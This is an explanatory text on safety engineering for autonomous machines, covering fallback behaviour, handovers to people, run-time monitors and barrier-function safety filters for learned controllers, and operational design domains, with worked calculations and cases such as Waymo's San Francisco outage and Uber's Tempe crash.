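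A drone that loses its radio link can hover and wait for the link to return, continue on its route, land where it is or fly home. Hovering uses up the battery, and landing immediately is dangerous if the drone is above a motorway. Flying home is often sensible, but it may stop being possible during the flight. A drone 6 kilometres from base that flies at 15 metres per second gets home in under seven minutes in still air, but takes about eleven minutes against a headwind of 6 metres per second. If it has only ten minutes of battery left in that wind, it should look for a nearer place to land. The software therefore has to keep recalculating the fallback during the flight, before anything goes wrong.

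### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled in the streets. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm its choice first. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller. With so many signals out at once, requests piled up, and some cars held up traffic while they waited for an answer.

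A queue like this can grow even when staff are only slightly overloaded. Suppose 20 people each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 40 a minute. If 45 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait nearly four minutes.

The outage may also have cut the link. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, although Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. Either way, this was a common-cause failure, because the same event created the need for help and made help harder to get.

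SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That is probably a count of stops, since Waymo reported 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area, and one car can stop several times. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the other cars, at least 63 by SFCTA's count. At least three cars obstructed emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

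Waiting at a dark junction is a reasonable fallback for a single car. But the definition of a minimal risk condition covers only one vehicle, and leaves out the effect of many vehicles stopping at once on streets that ambulances need. Waymo eventually switched to a fallback for the whole fleet, suspending the service and instructing its cars to pull over and park.

Waymo has since begun giving the cars more information about outages so that they cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also weakens a check that Waymo had added for safety. Waymo's account gives no figure for how often remote staff had told a car not to go, which would help in judging the change.

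The change did not end the wider problem. After gridlock involving Waymo cars on 4 July 2026, the mayor asked for statewide rules on driverless cars in emergencies and at major events (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars caused traffic jams at flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

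### Handing over to a person

A handover can prevent harm only if

time available > time to alert the person + time for the person to respond + time for the machine to react.

Exponent's review of driver studies, included in Cruise's filing, gives a lower bound for the middle term. Attentive drivers respond to an expected hazard in 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average, and to an unexpected one at night in about 2 to 3 seconds. These people were already driving, whereas someone watching a film in a self-driving car must also look up, find the hazard and work out what the car is doing.

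At 100 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes 2 to 3 seconds to respond travels 56 to 83 metres before braking begins, and braking takes another 55 metres. If the software hands over control 100 metres from an obstacle, even an attentive driver will hit it, whereas a car that brakes immediately will stop about 45 metres short of it. In Tempe, the alert reached the operator about 0.2 seconds before impact, which was too late for anyone to respond.

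Remote staff face the same limit and also depend on a communication link. Cruise's remote workers connected too late to prevent the pull-over. During the power cut, Waymo's staff had the authority to help but too many cars to attend to. SFCTA reports that, at a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell the city how many cars each remote operator covers.

Koopman argues that Cruise took its safety drivers out of the cars too early, and that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging. That is plausible, because a driver who felt the impact and reacted within two or three seconds would have been braking at about the time the car started moving again. But the driver would have had only 0.78 seconds after the pedestrian landed in the lane to prevent the initial impact. A person on board is much better protection against a machine continuing an obvious mistake than against a sudden hazard.

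The person also has to understand the situation, and good automation can make that harder. FDA warns that a closed loop may hold a patient's blood pressure steady by giving more and more of a drug, so that no pressure alarm sounds while the patient gets worse. A nurse who takes over when the device fails then has a much sicker patient than she expected from the monitor. She may also be out of practice, because the device normally makes these decisions.

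Handovers work best when the machine first reaches a state it can hold without help, then calls someone. A pump running at a suitable background rate can often give its user an hour or more to respond, and a car parked off the road can wait for a technician. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider how long users need to respond, whether they can reach the controls and what training they need, and to verify that users can carry out the task. A company with a fleet of cars would need to test its remote staff with as many simultaneous requests as a citywide failure would produce, with part of the phone network down, because testing one operator with one car would be too easy.

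## Can a simple safeguard make a learned controller safe?

A learned controller cannot reliably trigger its own fallback in time, because the error behind a dangerous command may also make the situation look normal to the controller. Engineers therefore add a run-time monitor, a separate part that checks the system in operation and can override the controller. This approach, called run-time assurance, is appealing because engineers can check a small monitor thoroughly, while a large neural network is far beyond current methods of proof.

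The idea already works with human pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

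### The Simplex architecture

Most run-time assurance follows the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha. The machine normally runs on a high-performance controller that has not been fully verified. A monitor checks the machine's state and switches to a simple, verified backup while the backup can still keep the machine safe. In the traditional version, the backup then stayed in control permanently (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, *Neural Simplex Architecture*, 2019). Newer versions can switch back to the high-performance controller.

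ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, sets out a version for aircraft, mainly unmanned ones. The unverified part, called the complex function, can be a neural network, an off-the-shelf autopilot or even a human pilot. Four verified parts surround it.

| Part | Job |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks that incoming data are valid and consistent |
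| Safety monitor | Detects dangerous behaviour and selects the source of commands |
| Switch | Passes on commands from exactly one source at a time |
| Recovery function | Supplies commands that keep the aircraft within safe limits |

The standard distinguishes the limit the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. Suppose a drone must stay below 120 metres, climbs at 5 metres per second and could take two seconds to level off. The threshold must then be 110 metres or lower. ASTM requires designers to count every delay, from sensor input to the end of the recovery.

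This arrangement has a large practical advantage. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, checking the safeguard gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat the check when they change the controller, for example by retraining its neural network.

### When to switch

A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish states that break no rule from states that are actually safe. The monitor therefore has to check whether the backup could still prevent a collision.

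Take a car with a clear distance *d* of 30 metres ahead. Its backup brakes at *a* = 6 metres per second squared after a response time *t* of 0.5 seconds, during which the car holds its speed *v*. Setting the stopping distance equal to *d* and solving for speed gives the highest safe speed:

*v*(max) = −*at* + √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) = −3 + √369 ≈ 16.2 metres per second,

or about 58 kilometres an hour. The monitor has to intervene before the car exceeds this speed, so it must look ahead to its next check. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds, the car is travelling at 15 metres per second, and an obstacle is 28 metres away. The learned controller proposes to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared.

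1. The monitor predicts the car's state at the next check if it accepts the command: 15.3 metres per second, with 26.5 metres left.
2. It calculates the stopping distance from that state: 7.7 metres of response and 19.5 metres of braking, or 27.2 metres in all.
3. That is more than 26.5 metres, so the monitor rejects the command and starts the backup.
4. The car stops after 26.25 metres, 1.75 metres short of the obstacle.

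A monitor that checked only the present state would have accepted the command because there was still enough room to stop, even though a tenth of a second later there would not have been.

The monitor also needs a rule for switching back, or control may flip rapidly between the two controllers. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, balanced a pendulum with a neural network and a simple backup controller. Their instability index is 0 when the pendulum is at rest upright and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup should be able to recover it. The backup takes over at 1 and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1.

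For an aircraft, the backup might be a turn or a climb. The monitor can simulate that manoeuvre from the current state and check that it stays within all limits and ends somewhere safe, such as a circle the aircraft can keep flying.

Intervening too early also causes problems. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They also had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when the pilots felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery was not a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

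### Changing a command as little as possible

Switching to full braking can be abrupt, and it abandons the task. A control barrier function allows a smaller correction. It is a formula *h*(*x*) that turns the machine's state *x*, such as its position and speed, into a safety margin. The margin is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. In the version that Kulkarni, Katragadda and colleagues (2026), in *Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture*, use for walking robots, every command must satisfy

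*h*(*x*ₖ₊₁) ≥ *γ*·*h*(*x*ₖ).

Here *k* is the control step number, and *γ* (0 ≤ *γ* < 1) is the share of the margin that must remain after each step. If the margin starts positive and every step meets the condition, the margin never becomes negative.

A typical filter takes the learned controller's command *u*(des) and finds the closest command *u* that meets the condition, which is the one that minimises ‖*u* − *u*(des)‖². *VLSA* (2025) applies this method to robots controlled by vision-language-action models.

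Suppose a robot's margin is its distance from a wall, *γ* is 0.9, and the filter runs ten times a second. At 1 metre from the wall, the robot may lose up to 10 centimetres of margin in the next step, so its speed limit towards the wall is 1 metre per second. If the learned controller commands 1.5 metres per second, the filter reduces the command to 1. At half a metre, the limit is 0.5. The filter doesn't change a command to back away.

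This margin works only for a robot that can change speed almost instantly. For the car, a suitable margin is *h* = *d* − *vt* − *v*²/(2*a*), the distance left over after an emergency stop. For more complicated machines, it is hard to find a margin for which a safe command always exists.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid part of this difficulty by blending two commands:

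*u* = (1 − *λ*)·*u*(pilot) + *λ*·*u*(backup).

The weight *λ* is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from its limits and reaches 1 at the edge of the safe region. In September 2024, the researchers tested the method on a modified F-16, with limits on altitude, position and g-force. The system passed all 14 test points, even when the pilot tried to break the limits. The pilot was human, so the flights did not test the safeguard with a learned controller.

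### Keeping a distance from other drivers

A wall stays where it is, but other drivers may brake or swerve. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, calculates minimum distances from assumptions about what other drivers might do. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum gap is

*d*(min) = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*a*(acc)*ρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*(acc)*ρ*)²/(2*b*(min)) − *v*(front)²/(2*b*(max)),

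or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- *v*ᵣ and *v*(front), the speeds of the rear and front cars
- *ρ*, the rear car's response time
- *a*(acc), the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time
- *b*(min), the braking that the rear car will at least achieve afterwards
- *b*(max), the hardest braking expected of the front car

If both cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres an hour), with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a*(acc) = 2, *b*(min) = 6 and *b*(max) = 8 metres per second squared, the minimum gap is 30 metres. If the gap becomes smaller, the rear car must brake. Other RSS rules cover cutting in, right of way and places where a parked van or a corner might hide someone.

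A car that follows these rules can still be in a crash if another driver behaves in a way the rules don't account for. Under RSS, the car would not be responsible for that crash, which may matter in court, but the people inside could still be hurt.

### Speed and dose caps

Some safeguards are much simpler. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, the 2025 edition of its standard for industrial robots, lists speed-limit monitoring and limits on stopping time and stopping distance among a robot's safety functions. If an arm can move at no more than 0.25 metres per second and always stops within 0.4 seconds, it travels at most 10 centimetres after a stop signal, whatever its main program commands. The safeguard needs to measure only the arm's movement, so it still works if a camera fails to detect a person.

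Insulin pumps have similar caps. An FDA clearance letter of February 2026, reproduced by Innolitics, describes Medtronic software with an optional maximum for a single dose (bolus). A separate function suspends insulin when the sensor reading is low or the software predicts that it will be. Each suspension lasts 30 minutes to two hours, which limits the harm from a false low reading. The letter describes both features as part of manual mode, in which users set their own doses.

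A dose cap does not depend on the glucose sensor, but it is crude. Someone who sometimes needs 10 units for a large meal has to set the cap at least that high, and 10 units given by mistake at bedtime could still be dangerous. The suspend function can respond to the person's glucose level, but only if the sensor measures it correctly.

### Trials with learned controllers

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) tests a safeguard on a physical indoor robot. A large model interprets the camera image and the instruction, then passes a short summary to a much smaller network, which also receives 11 lidar distances and chooses the action. The researchers determined in advance the region where the small network acts safely regardless of the summary it receives. Outside that region, a shield replaces any unsafe action.

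Other tests used control barrier functions. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) protected a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, and *SAGE* (2026) filtered the commands of simulated robots carrying a load together.

| Test | Collisions without safeguard | Collisions with safeguard | Task success without | Task success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
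| Corsi and colleagues | 27.8% of runs | 0 | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| *Multi-Link Safety Filtering* | 65.6% of runs | 27.3% of runs | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| *SAGE* | 127.5 per 1,000 steps | 1.9 per 1,000 steps | 67.3% | 59.3% |

Corsi and colleagues' result is encouraging, but it comes from only 18 runs. Although none of them had a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 15 per cent. The robot also failed nearly two in five tasks, with or without the safeguard.

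In physical tests by Kulkarni and colleagues, a four-legged robot's collision rate was 0.67 with a standard path planner that lacked the barrier and 0.20 with the language-guided model and the barrier. In another comparison, the rates were 0.91 and 0.08. These figures do not show how often the language-guided model would have crashed without the barrier.

How much a safeguard reduces performance depends on how it intervenes. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) tested a filter that slows a robot arm but keeps it on the path chosen by its learned controller. The physical arm succeeded about 80 per cent of the time with or without the filter, and had no recorded safety violations with it. The success rate was 37 per cent higher than with a control barrier filter, probably because pushing an arm off its path puts it in positions that were rare in its training data, as happens to a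 lane-keeping program after it drifts.

Training can recover some of the lost performance. In *SAGE*, a retrained controller with the same type of filter succeeded 71.0 per cent of the time, better than the original controller without a filter. A badly matched filter can reduce safety. In *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026), the share of safe runs in one task fell from 57.8 to 18.2 per cent with a filter trained in advance, but was 80.2 per cent with a filter that kept adapting to the controller and its surroundings. However, a safeguard that learns during operation is harder to verify, and ease of verification is part of the reason for using one.

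Nesti and colleagues also tested a small rover driven by a neural network. As obstacles get closer, its safeguard limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stops the rover until a person allows it to continue. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safeguard triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. The researchers also simulated a cyber-attack that doubled the network's speed commands, and the rover still finished the course without a collision. They did not repeat the tests without the safeguard, so the trials show that the mechanism works but not how many collisions it prevents.

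### Hazards that nobody wrote down

A safeguard can enforce only limits written in a form it can check. "Stay 30 centimetres from every obstacle" is easy to express that way, but "Do not block an ambulance" is much harder. A barrier against collisions would not have prevented Waymo cars from stopping in front of emergency crews. Kulkarni and colleagues measure safety as distance on a flat map, which would not show a downward staircase unless the mapping software marked it as an obstacle.

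Engineers can add rules as they discover hazards, but the rules may conflict. If a cyclist is beside the car and a child runs out ahead, the monitor may find no command that satisfies both distance limits. Auto GCAS needed exceptions for landing and aerial refuelling, when its normal recovery would be dangerous.

F3269 deals with this by requiring designers to work out the conditions in which a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can handle it, and to use the system only in those conditions. This makes the guarantee clearer but narrower. A drone whose monitor detects ice on its propellers has no protection if none of its recovery functions can fly it with the ice.

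### When both parts have the same false picture

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance describe a self-parking car whose emergency brake works only if a neural network detects the obstacle. If the planner relies on the same detections, a missed pedestrian can lead to a common-cause failure, in which the car drives towards her and the brake doesn't respond.

Even a small overlap between the controller's failures and the safeguard's can make accidents much more frequent, as with paired sensors. Suppose a safeguard misses one dangerous command in 100, independently of the controller's errors. If one in ten dangerous commands instead comes from a false perception that misleads both the controller and the safeguard, accidents become about 11 times as frequent.

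Designers usually give the safeguard its own sensors and simpler software. On Nesti and colleagues' rover, only the learned part uses the camera, while the safeguard uses lidar distances and runs in an isolated part of the computer. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) adds that designers must assure the monitor to a higher level than the learned part and show that no failure of the learned part can disable it.

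The choice of sensor can greatly affect how often a robot with a safety filter collides. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) compared safety filters on a physical humanoid robot before adjusting them with real-world data. The collision rate was 0.3 with a lidar-only filter and 0.8 with a vision-only filter.

Separate sensors make the controller and safeguard less likely to fail together, but cannot rule it out. The rover's learned controller and safeguard share a lidar, so a glass door could cause both to fail. Most of the remaining collisions in Kulkarni and colleagues' tests involved obstacles missing from the map. An out-of-distribution detector could warn that a scene is unfamiliar, but it would be another learned part with errors of its own.

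### When the model of the world is wrong

Kulkarni and colleagues prove that their robots cannot collide if the robots move exactly as the model predicts, the map is right, a safe backup command always exists, and the robots start in a safe state. The proof is sound, but a loose carpet could make a robot move differently than the model predicts.

Suppose the car with 30 metres of clear road is driving on wet leaves, which reduce its braking from 6 to 4 metres per second squared. At the supposedly safe speed of 16.2 metres per second, it would hit the obstacle at about 34 kilometres an hour. Designers can allow for this by assuming the weaker braking from the start, which lowers the highest safe speed to 13.6 metres per second, or 49 kilometres an hour. The car would then drive more slowly than necessary on dry roads, unless it could measure the grip reliably.

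Engineers also have to allow for smaller errors. In the F-16 tests, the measured g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft took a moment to respond to commands. The model also left out wind. A margin inside the official limit can absorb such errors if engineers know roughly how large they are.

People are harder to allow for. In the RSS example, if the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the rear car needs a gap of about 38 metres instead of 30. A designer could assume the harder braking everywhere, but other drivers are more likely to cut into a wider gap. The most cautious assumption about pedestrians is that anyone at the kerb may sprint into the road, but a car that always allowed for this would barely move in a city. Designers therefore have to choose which behaviour to treat as reasonable, and the guarantee does not cover the rest.

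The backup can also be wrong. Engineers usually verify it in advance, which favours simple backups such as braking. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace this verification, so even a neural network can serve as the backup. Those checks still rely on a model of how the machine and its surroundings will move.

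Even a very good safeguard needs a reasonably good controller. A safeguard that fails once in 1,000 interventions will fail on average about every 100 days if the controller needs it ten times a day, but only every 1,000 years if the controller needs it once a year. ASTM therefore advises designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

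## What does an operational design domain do, and where does it fail?

A run-time safeguard protects people only under the conditions its designers assumed, such as a dry road or an accurate map. The operational design domain (ODD) is the written list of those conditions for the whole machine. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines it as the operating conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function". The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, a vehicle development standards association, repeats that definition and gives two examples. A slow shuttle's domain may include city routes shared with pedestrians and cyclists, while a motorway system's may be limited to four-lane divided roads in dry weather.

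### Scenery, environment and moving objects

The standard ISO 34503 (2023) sorts the conditions in an operational design domain into three groups. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, including road surfaces, junctions, traffic lights and bridges that open. Environmental conditions include weather, dust, light and radio connection. Dynamic elements are the moving objects, including the vehicle.

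These groups come from PAS 1883, which the British Standards Institution (BSI) published as *Operational design domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020). BSI withdrew that edition in March 2025, and *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is now a guide to applying the ISO standard.

A domain for a small delivery robot might look like this.

| | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
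| Scenery | Mapped pavements at least 1.5 m wide, crossings with signals | Stairs, roadworks, slopes above 8% |
| Environment | Daylight, 0–35 °C, rain up to 4 mm an hour, working phone signal | Snow, ice, visibility below 50 m |
| Moving objects | Adults, children, cyclists, dogs on leads; the robot itself at up to 6 km/h | Dense crowds |

ISO asks for objective boundaries, so a rainfall limit of "4 millimetres an hour" is better than "light rain", and "dense crowds" still needs a numerical definition. The format also allows conditional limits, such as a top speed of 3 kilometres an hour when it rains.

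It is hard to know how much detail an operational design domain should include. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot whose domain lists "walls". A lidar may not detect a glass wall, so the list should specify the material. Similarly, a shuttle's domain should distinguish children from adults if the difference affects safety. But each added distinction multiplies the number of combinations to analyse.

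### What the list is for

An operational design domain (ODD) reduces what a company has to prove. If a robot's ODD excludes stairs, the company doesn't need to show that the robot can climb them, but it must show that the robot will stay off them.

Developers also use the list to organise testing. Under ISO 34503, they derive test scenarios from the domain, then compare the set with the domain to look for gaps. A scenario adds events to the domain's conditions. For example, if the domain includes wet crossings in daylight, a scenario might have a child run back across one for a dropped toy. ISO also calls for tests outside the domain, to check that nobody can misuse the system there.

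Finally, the machine can use the limits to refuse a job or end one early. Waymo's passengers cannot choose a destination outside the approved area, and its cars are designed to stop safely if something like a snowstorm begins. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report by the engineering company and its partners for Britain's Department for Transport, quotes Waymo's account of both.

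Other industries have long set similar limits. A medical device's intended use states its purpose and often which patients it is for. Under ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, designers set limits on a machine's use, space and working life, and consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. These limits rely heavily on people to apply them. A doctor decides whether a patient fits an insulin pump's intended use, and the pump cannot check the wearer's age. A driverless machine has to check many of its own limits, minute by minute, because nobody is there to do it.

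The use of operational design domains (ODDs) has spread from roads to other transport. *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems*, by WMG, a University of Warwick department that promotes the approach, describes an ODD taxonomy for aviation, BSI Flex 1904. It also reports wide adoption in shipping, where specialists are still working out how the ODD fits with the related concept of an "operational envelope".

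### The place where the machine works

A company can exclude roadworks from its robot's operational design domain (ODD), but a contractor can still dig up the pavement while the robot is out. HORIBA MIRA therefore separates the ODD, which describes the conditions the robot is designed for, from the target operating domain, which describes the place where it will be deployed. ISO 34503 makes the same distinction and adds a third term, current operational domain, for the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment.

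In HORIBA MIRA's example, a vehicle's ODD includes roundabouts with a radius of 4 to 25 metres. If the roundabouts in one town measure 4 to 15 metres, the larger ones don't matter for that deployment. If a survey then finds one of 3.8 metres, the company has to extend the design or choose another route. Excluding the small roundabout from the ODD would not help if the vehicle still drove through it.

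HORIBA MIRA argues that the target domain must name actual streets. It would not allow a company to test only in Greenwich and Coventry and then deploy in Milton Keynes. A slightly different road marking, or an object that reflects radar oddly, could change the vehicle's behaviour even if no person noticed the difference. Britain already assesses train drivers for particular routes, whereas a car driver's licence covers every road because people adapt well to new ones.

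Some of the organisations that HORIBA MIRA consulted objected that local testing would make it harder to expand, and wanted to "approve once, deploy anywhere". The report accepts less local testing where a system has already worked in similar places. That seems a reasonable compromise, but the report dates from 2022 and newer systems may transfer between cities better. A company that says its system transfers better can test the claim by predicting the system's performance in a new city before driving there.

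### Ten attributes, ten million combinations

Even a short list of conditions produces more combinations than anyone can test. Suppose the robot's designers choose ten attributes, such as rain, light and pavement width, and divide each into five values. That gives

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

combinations. At one minute each, testing them all would take more than 18 years. HORIBA MIRA's example has 20 attributes with ten values each, which makes 10²⁰ combinations, too many even for simulation.

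Pairwise testing, a common shortcut, requires every pair of values from two different attributes to appear together in at least one test. Ten attributes with five values each form 45 pairs of attributes, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 value pairs. Each test covers 45 of them. With an orthogonal array, a table that spreads the values evenly, 50 tests cover every value pair twice.

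Those 50 tests will include rain with low sun, and low sun with a pushchair, but they may not include all three together. Ten attributes produce 15,000 combinations of three values. Each test contains 120 of them, so 50 tests cover at most 6,000 and miss at least 60 per cent. If the robot fails only when rain, low sun and a pushchair coincide, pairwise testing will probably miss the failure.

Some failures do not appear in the table. The robot might cope with rain at 2 and 3 millimetres an hour but fail at 2.6, when drops collect on the lens. It might also handle a cyclist and a child separately but fail when one appears from behind the other. HORIBA MIRA warns against assuming that engineers can cut a test programme by a factor of billions without losing coverage. Sampling works best when engineers know which conditions the system treats alike, which is hard to establish for a learned component.

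Limiting a robot to a fixed route reduces the number of tests needed, but the results then support no claim about other streets. Suppose six of the robot's ten attributes describe the street layout and four describe weather and traffic. A general domain has 15,625 possible layouts. If the robot's route has 40 distinct places, testing each with all 625 combinations of weather and traffic takes 25,000 tests, about 1/390 of the number needed to cover every layout. Each new place adds another 625 tests, so the total grows in proportion to the number of places instead of multiplying with each attribute.

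### How Uber enforced its limits

Uber unevenly enforced the operational design domain for its test programme in Tempe, where one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. According to the NTSB, Uber limited testing to 45 mph (72 km/h) on urban and rural roads other than highways. The company excluded heavy rain, falling snow and snow on the ground, but did not restrict testing by lighting conditions.

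Software enforced the geographical limit. An operator could switch on automated driving only on a route that Uber had mapped, and the car continually checked its position against the map. Before the car left the mapped area, the system alerted the operator to take over. If the operator did not, the system sounded a second alert and began to slow the car gradually.

For other limits, such as weather, Uber relied on the operator. She could see rain but had to judge when it became heavy. She was alone in the car and also had to watch the road, supervise the software and report unusual events.

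Stricter enforcement would not have prevented the crash, because the car was inside every limit the NTSB lists. It was on a dry, mapped route, travelling at no more than 45 mph, and driving at night was allowed. The software was bad at handling people who cross away from a crosswalk, but the listed limits do not mention this condition, which had the same effect as permitting it.

### Detecting the edge of the domain

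A machine can usually check its location against a map, as Uber's cars did. Weather limits are harder to check because the machine may have no sensor that measures the limited quantity. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that relies on its automatic wipers instead, treating the rain as too heavy when they switch to their fast setting. This is acceptable if the wipers always speed up before the rain reaches the limit.

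Sensors also take time to respond, so the machine needs a margin. Suppose the delivery robot's limit is 4 millimetres of rain an hour, its rain sensor lags by two minutes, and it needs another two minutes to reach a safe place to wait. If rain can strengthen by 0.5 millimetres an hour every minute, the robot has to head there when the sensor reads 2 millimetres an hour. As a result, it will stay indoors on many days when it could have worked.

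Near the boundary, control can switch back and forth, as it can between a learned controller and its backup. Hawkins and colleagues describe an autonomous ship that can steer itself only in wide channels. As the width varies, the ship may keep handing control to its crew and taking it back. A stricter limit for restarting solves the problem here too. For example, the delivery robot might stop at 2 millimetres an hour and restart only after the rate has stayed below 1 for ten minutes.

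A system can continue through some brief changes in conditions without stopping. A motorway system that needs clear lane markings may cross a short stretch of faded ones by using its map and following the car ahead. If the markings stay faint, it has to hand over control or stop.

Some conditions change too fast for any margin to help. Suppose a car at 100 kilometres an hour enters a fog bank where it can see only 40 metres. With a half-second response and good brakes, it needs 69 metres to stop. To stop within 40 metres, it would have to slow to about 74 kilometres an hour. Slowing to that speed gently, at 2 metres per second squared, takes about four seconds and 103 metres, and until then the car could hit something it had not yet seen. Hard braking shortens the distance to about 40 metres, but a driver behind in the same fog may not see the car in time to avoid hitting it.

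Handing over to a person would take even longer. Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that a driver can need around 35 seconds to regain stable steering, and in that time the car would travel nearly a kilometre. They also give the example of a flash flood, which a car cannot anticipate. For exits like these, the fallback has to work in conditions that the designers excluded from the domain.

Other exits are so gradual that the machine may not detect them. In another of their examples, an agricultural robot can work in rain but not in snow. On a cold day the rain turns to sleet and then to snow, and the robot cannot detect the point at which it should have stopped.

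### Deriving the domain from data

Experts usually write an ODD early in development, when they know least about how conditions interact. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving it from data recorded during operation instead.

Each recorded state that belongs in the domain, such as a combination of altitude and climb rate, becomes an anchor point. A new state *x* gets a score *α*ᵢ(*x*) for each anchor, close to 1 if the two are nearly the same and close to 0 if they are far apart. The method combines the scores into one:

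*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*₁(*x*)) × (1 − *α*₂(*x*)) × …

If three anchors give scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the combined score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.76. The state counts as inside the domain if the combined score reaches a threshold, which the researchers set by conformal prediction. If engineers know that certain states lie outside the domain, the method narrows the influence of nearby anchors until those states score below a set limit.

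The researchers tested the method on data for two parts of a planned aircraft collision-avoidance system, one that advises on vertical manoeuvres and one that advises on horizontal turns. The true domain was already known, so they could check its answers on a million test points for each part.

| | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor points | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Accepted points that were truly inside | over 99% | over 99% |
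| Points truly inside that the method accepted | 59% | 46% |

The derived domain rarely included conditions it should have excluded, but it rejected about half of the conditions in which the system was meant to work. The researchers had set the threshold to exclude only 10 per cent of valid states. That figure holds for states like the recorded ones, but many test points came from parts of the domain that the recordings did not cover. An aircraft that relied on this boundary would often classify normal conditions as outside its domain.

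The method did much better than a convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data. In one test, the researchers removed a region from the vertical data. The hull still accepted 55 per cent of points from that region, because it includes any gap between the surrounding data. The method accepted 4.2 per cent, and 0.55 per cent once it had examples of states to exclude.

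Because the score falls gradually as conditions become less familiar, a machine could also use it as an early warning. But a high score means only that similar conditions are in the data. Christensen and colleagues point out that dangerous conditions in the recordings remain inside the derived domain. If Uber had built a domain from its earlier trips along the Tempe route, driving there at night would almost certainly have been inside it. The researchers have not tested the method on mislabelled data or on conditions that change after development. They present it as a supplement to expert judgement.

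### Conditions that nobody listed

The most serious objection to the ODD is that it contains only the conditions that the people who wrote it thought of. ISO 34503 states that no practical definition will cover everything in the place where the system is deployed.

One answer is to treat everything unlisted as outside the domain. This works well for places. A robot limited to mapped pavements will stay out of a new shopping centre even if nobody told it about the building. The approach fails when the list omits an attribute that nobody measures. If the list includes adults on mapped pavements in daylight, it also includes a man carrying a mattress there, because it doesn't specify what people may be carrying.

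A standard taxonomy helps people defining an operational design domain remember things they might leave out. HORIBA MIRA found PAS 1883 useful for environmental conditions, but thought its coverage of moving objects far too thin. ISO 34503 still has about eight pages on scenery and about two on moving objects. That imbalance matters because the gap in Uber's limits concerned how people move, and a list of road-user types would not have filled it without also describing how they behave.

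The objection is decisive against the claim that a machine is safe because it passed tests across its whole ODD, but much weaker against using the ODD to restrict a machine. Limiting a robot to a few mapped streets reduces the number of unlisted situations it meets. A speed limit of 6 kilometres an hour makes a collision with the man and his mattress less dangerous, even though nobody anticipated that situation.

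## How are unforeseen situations found and fixed?

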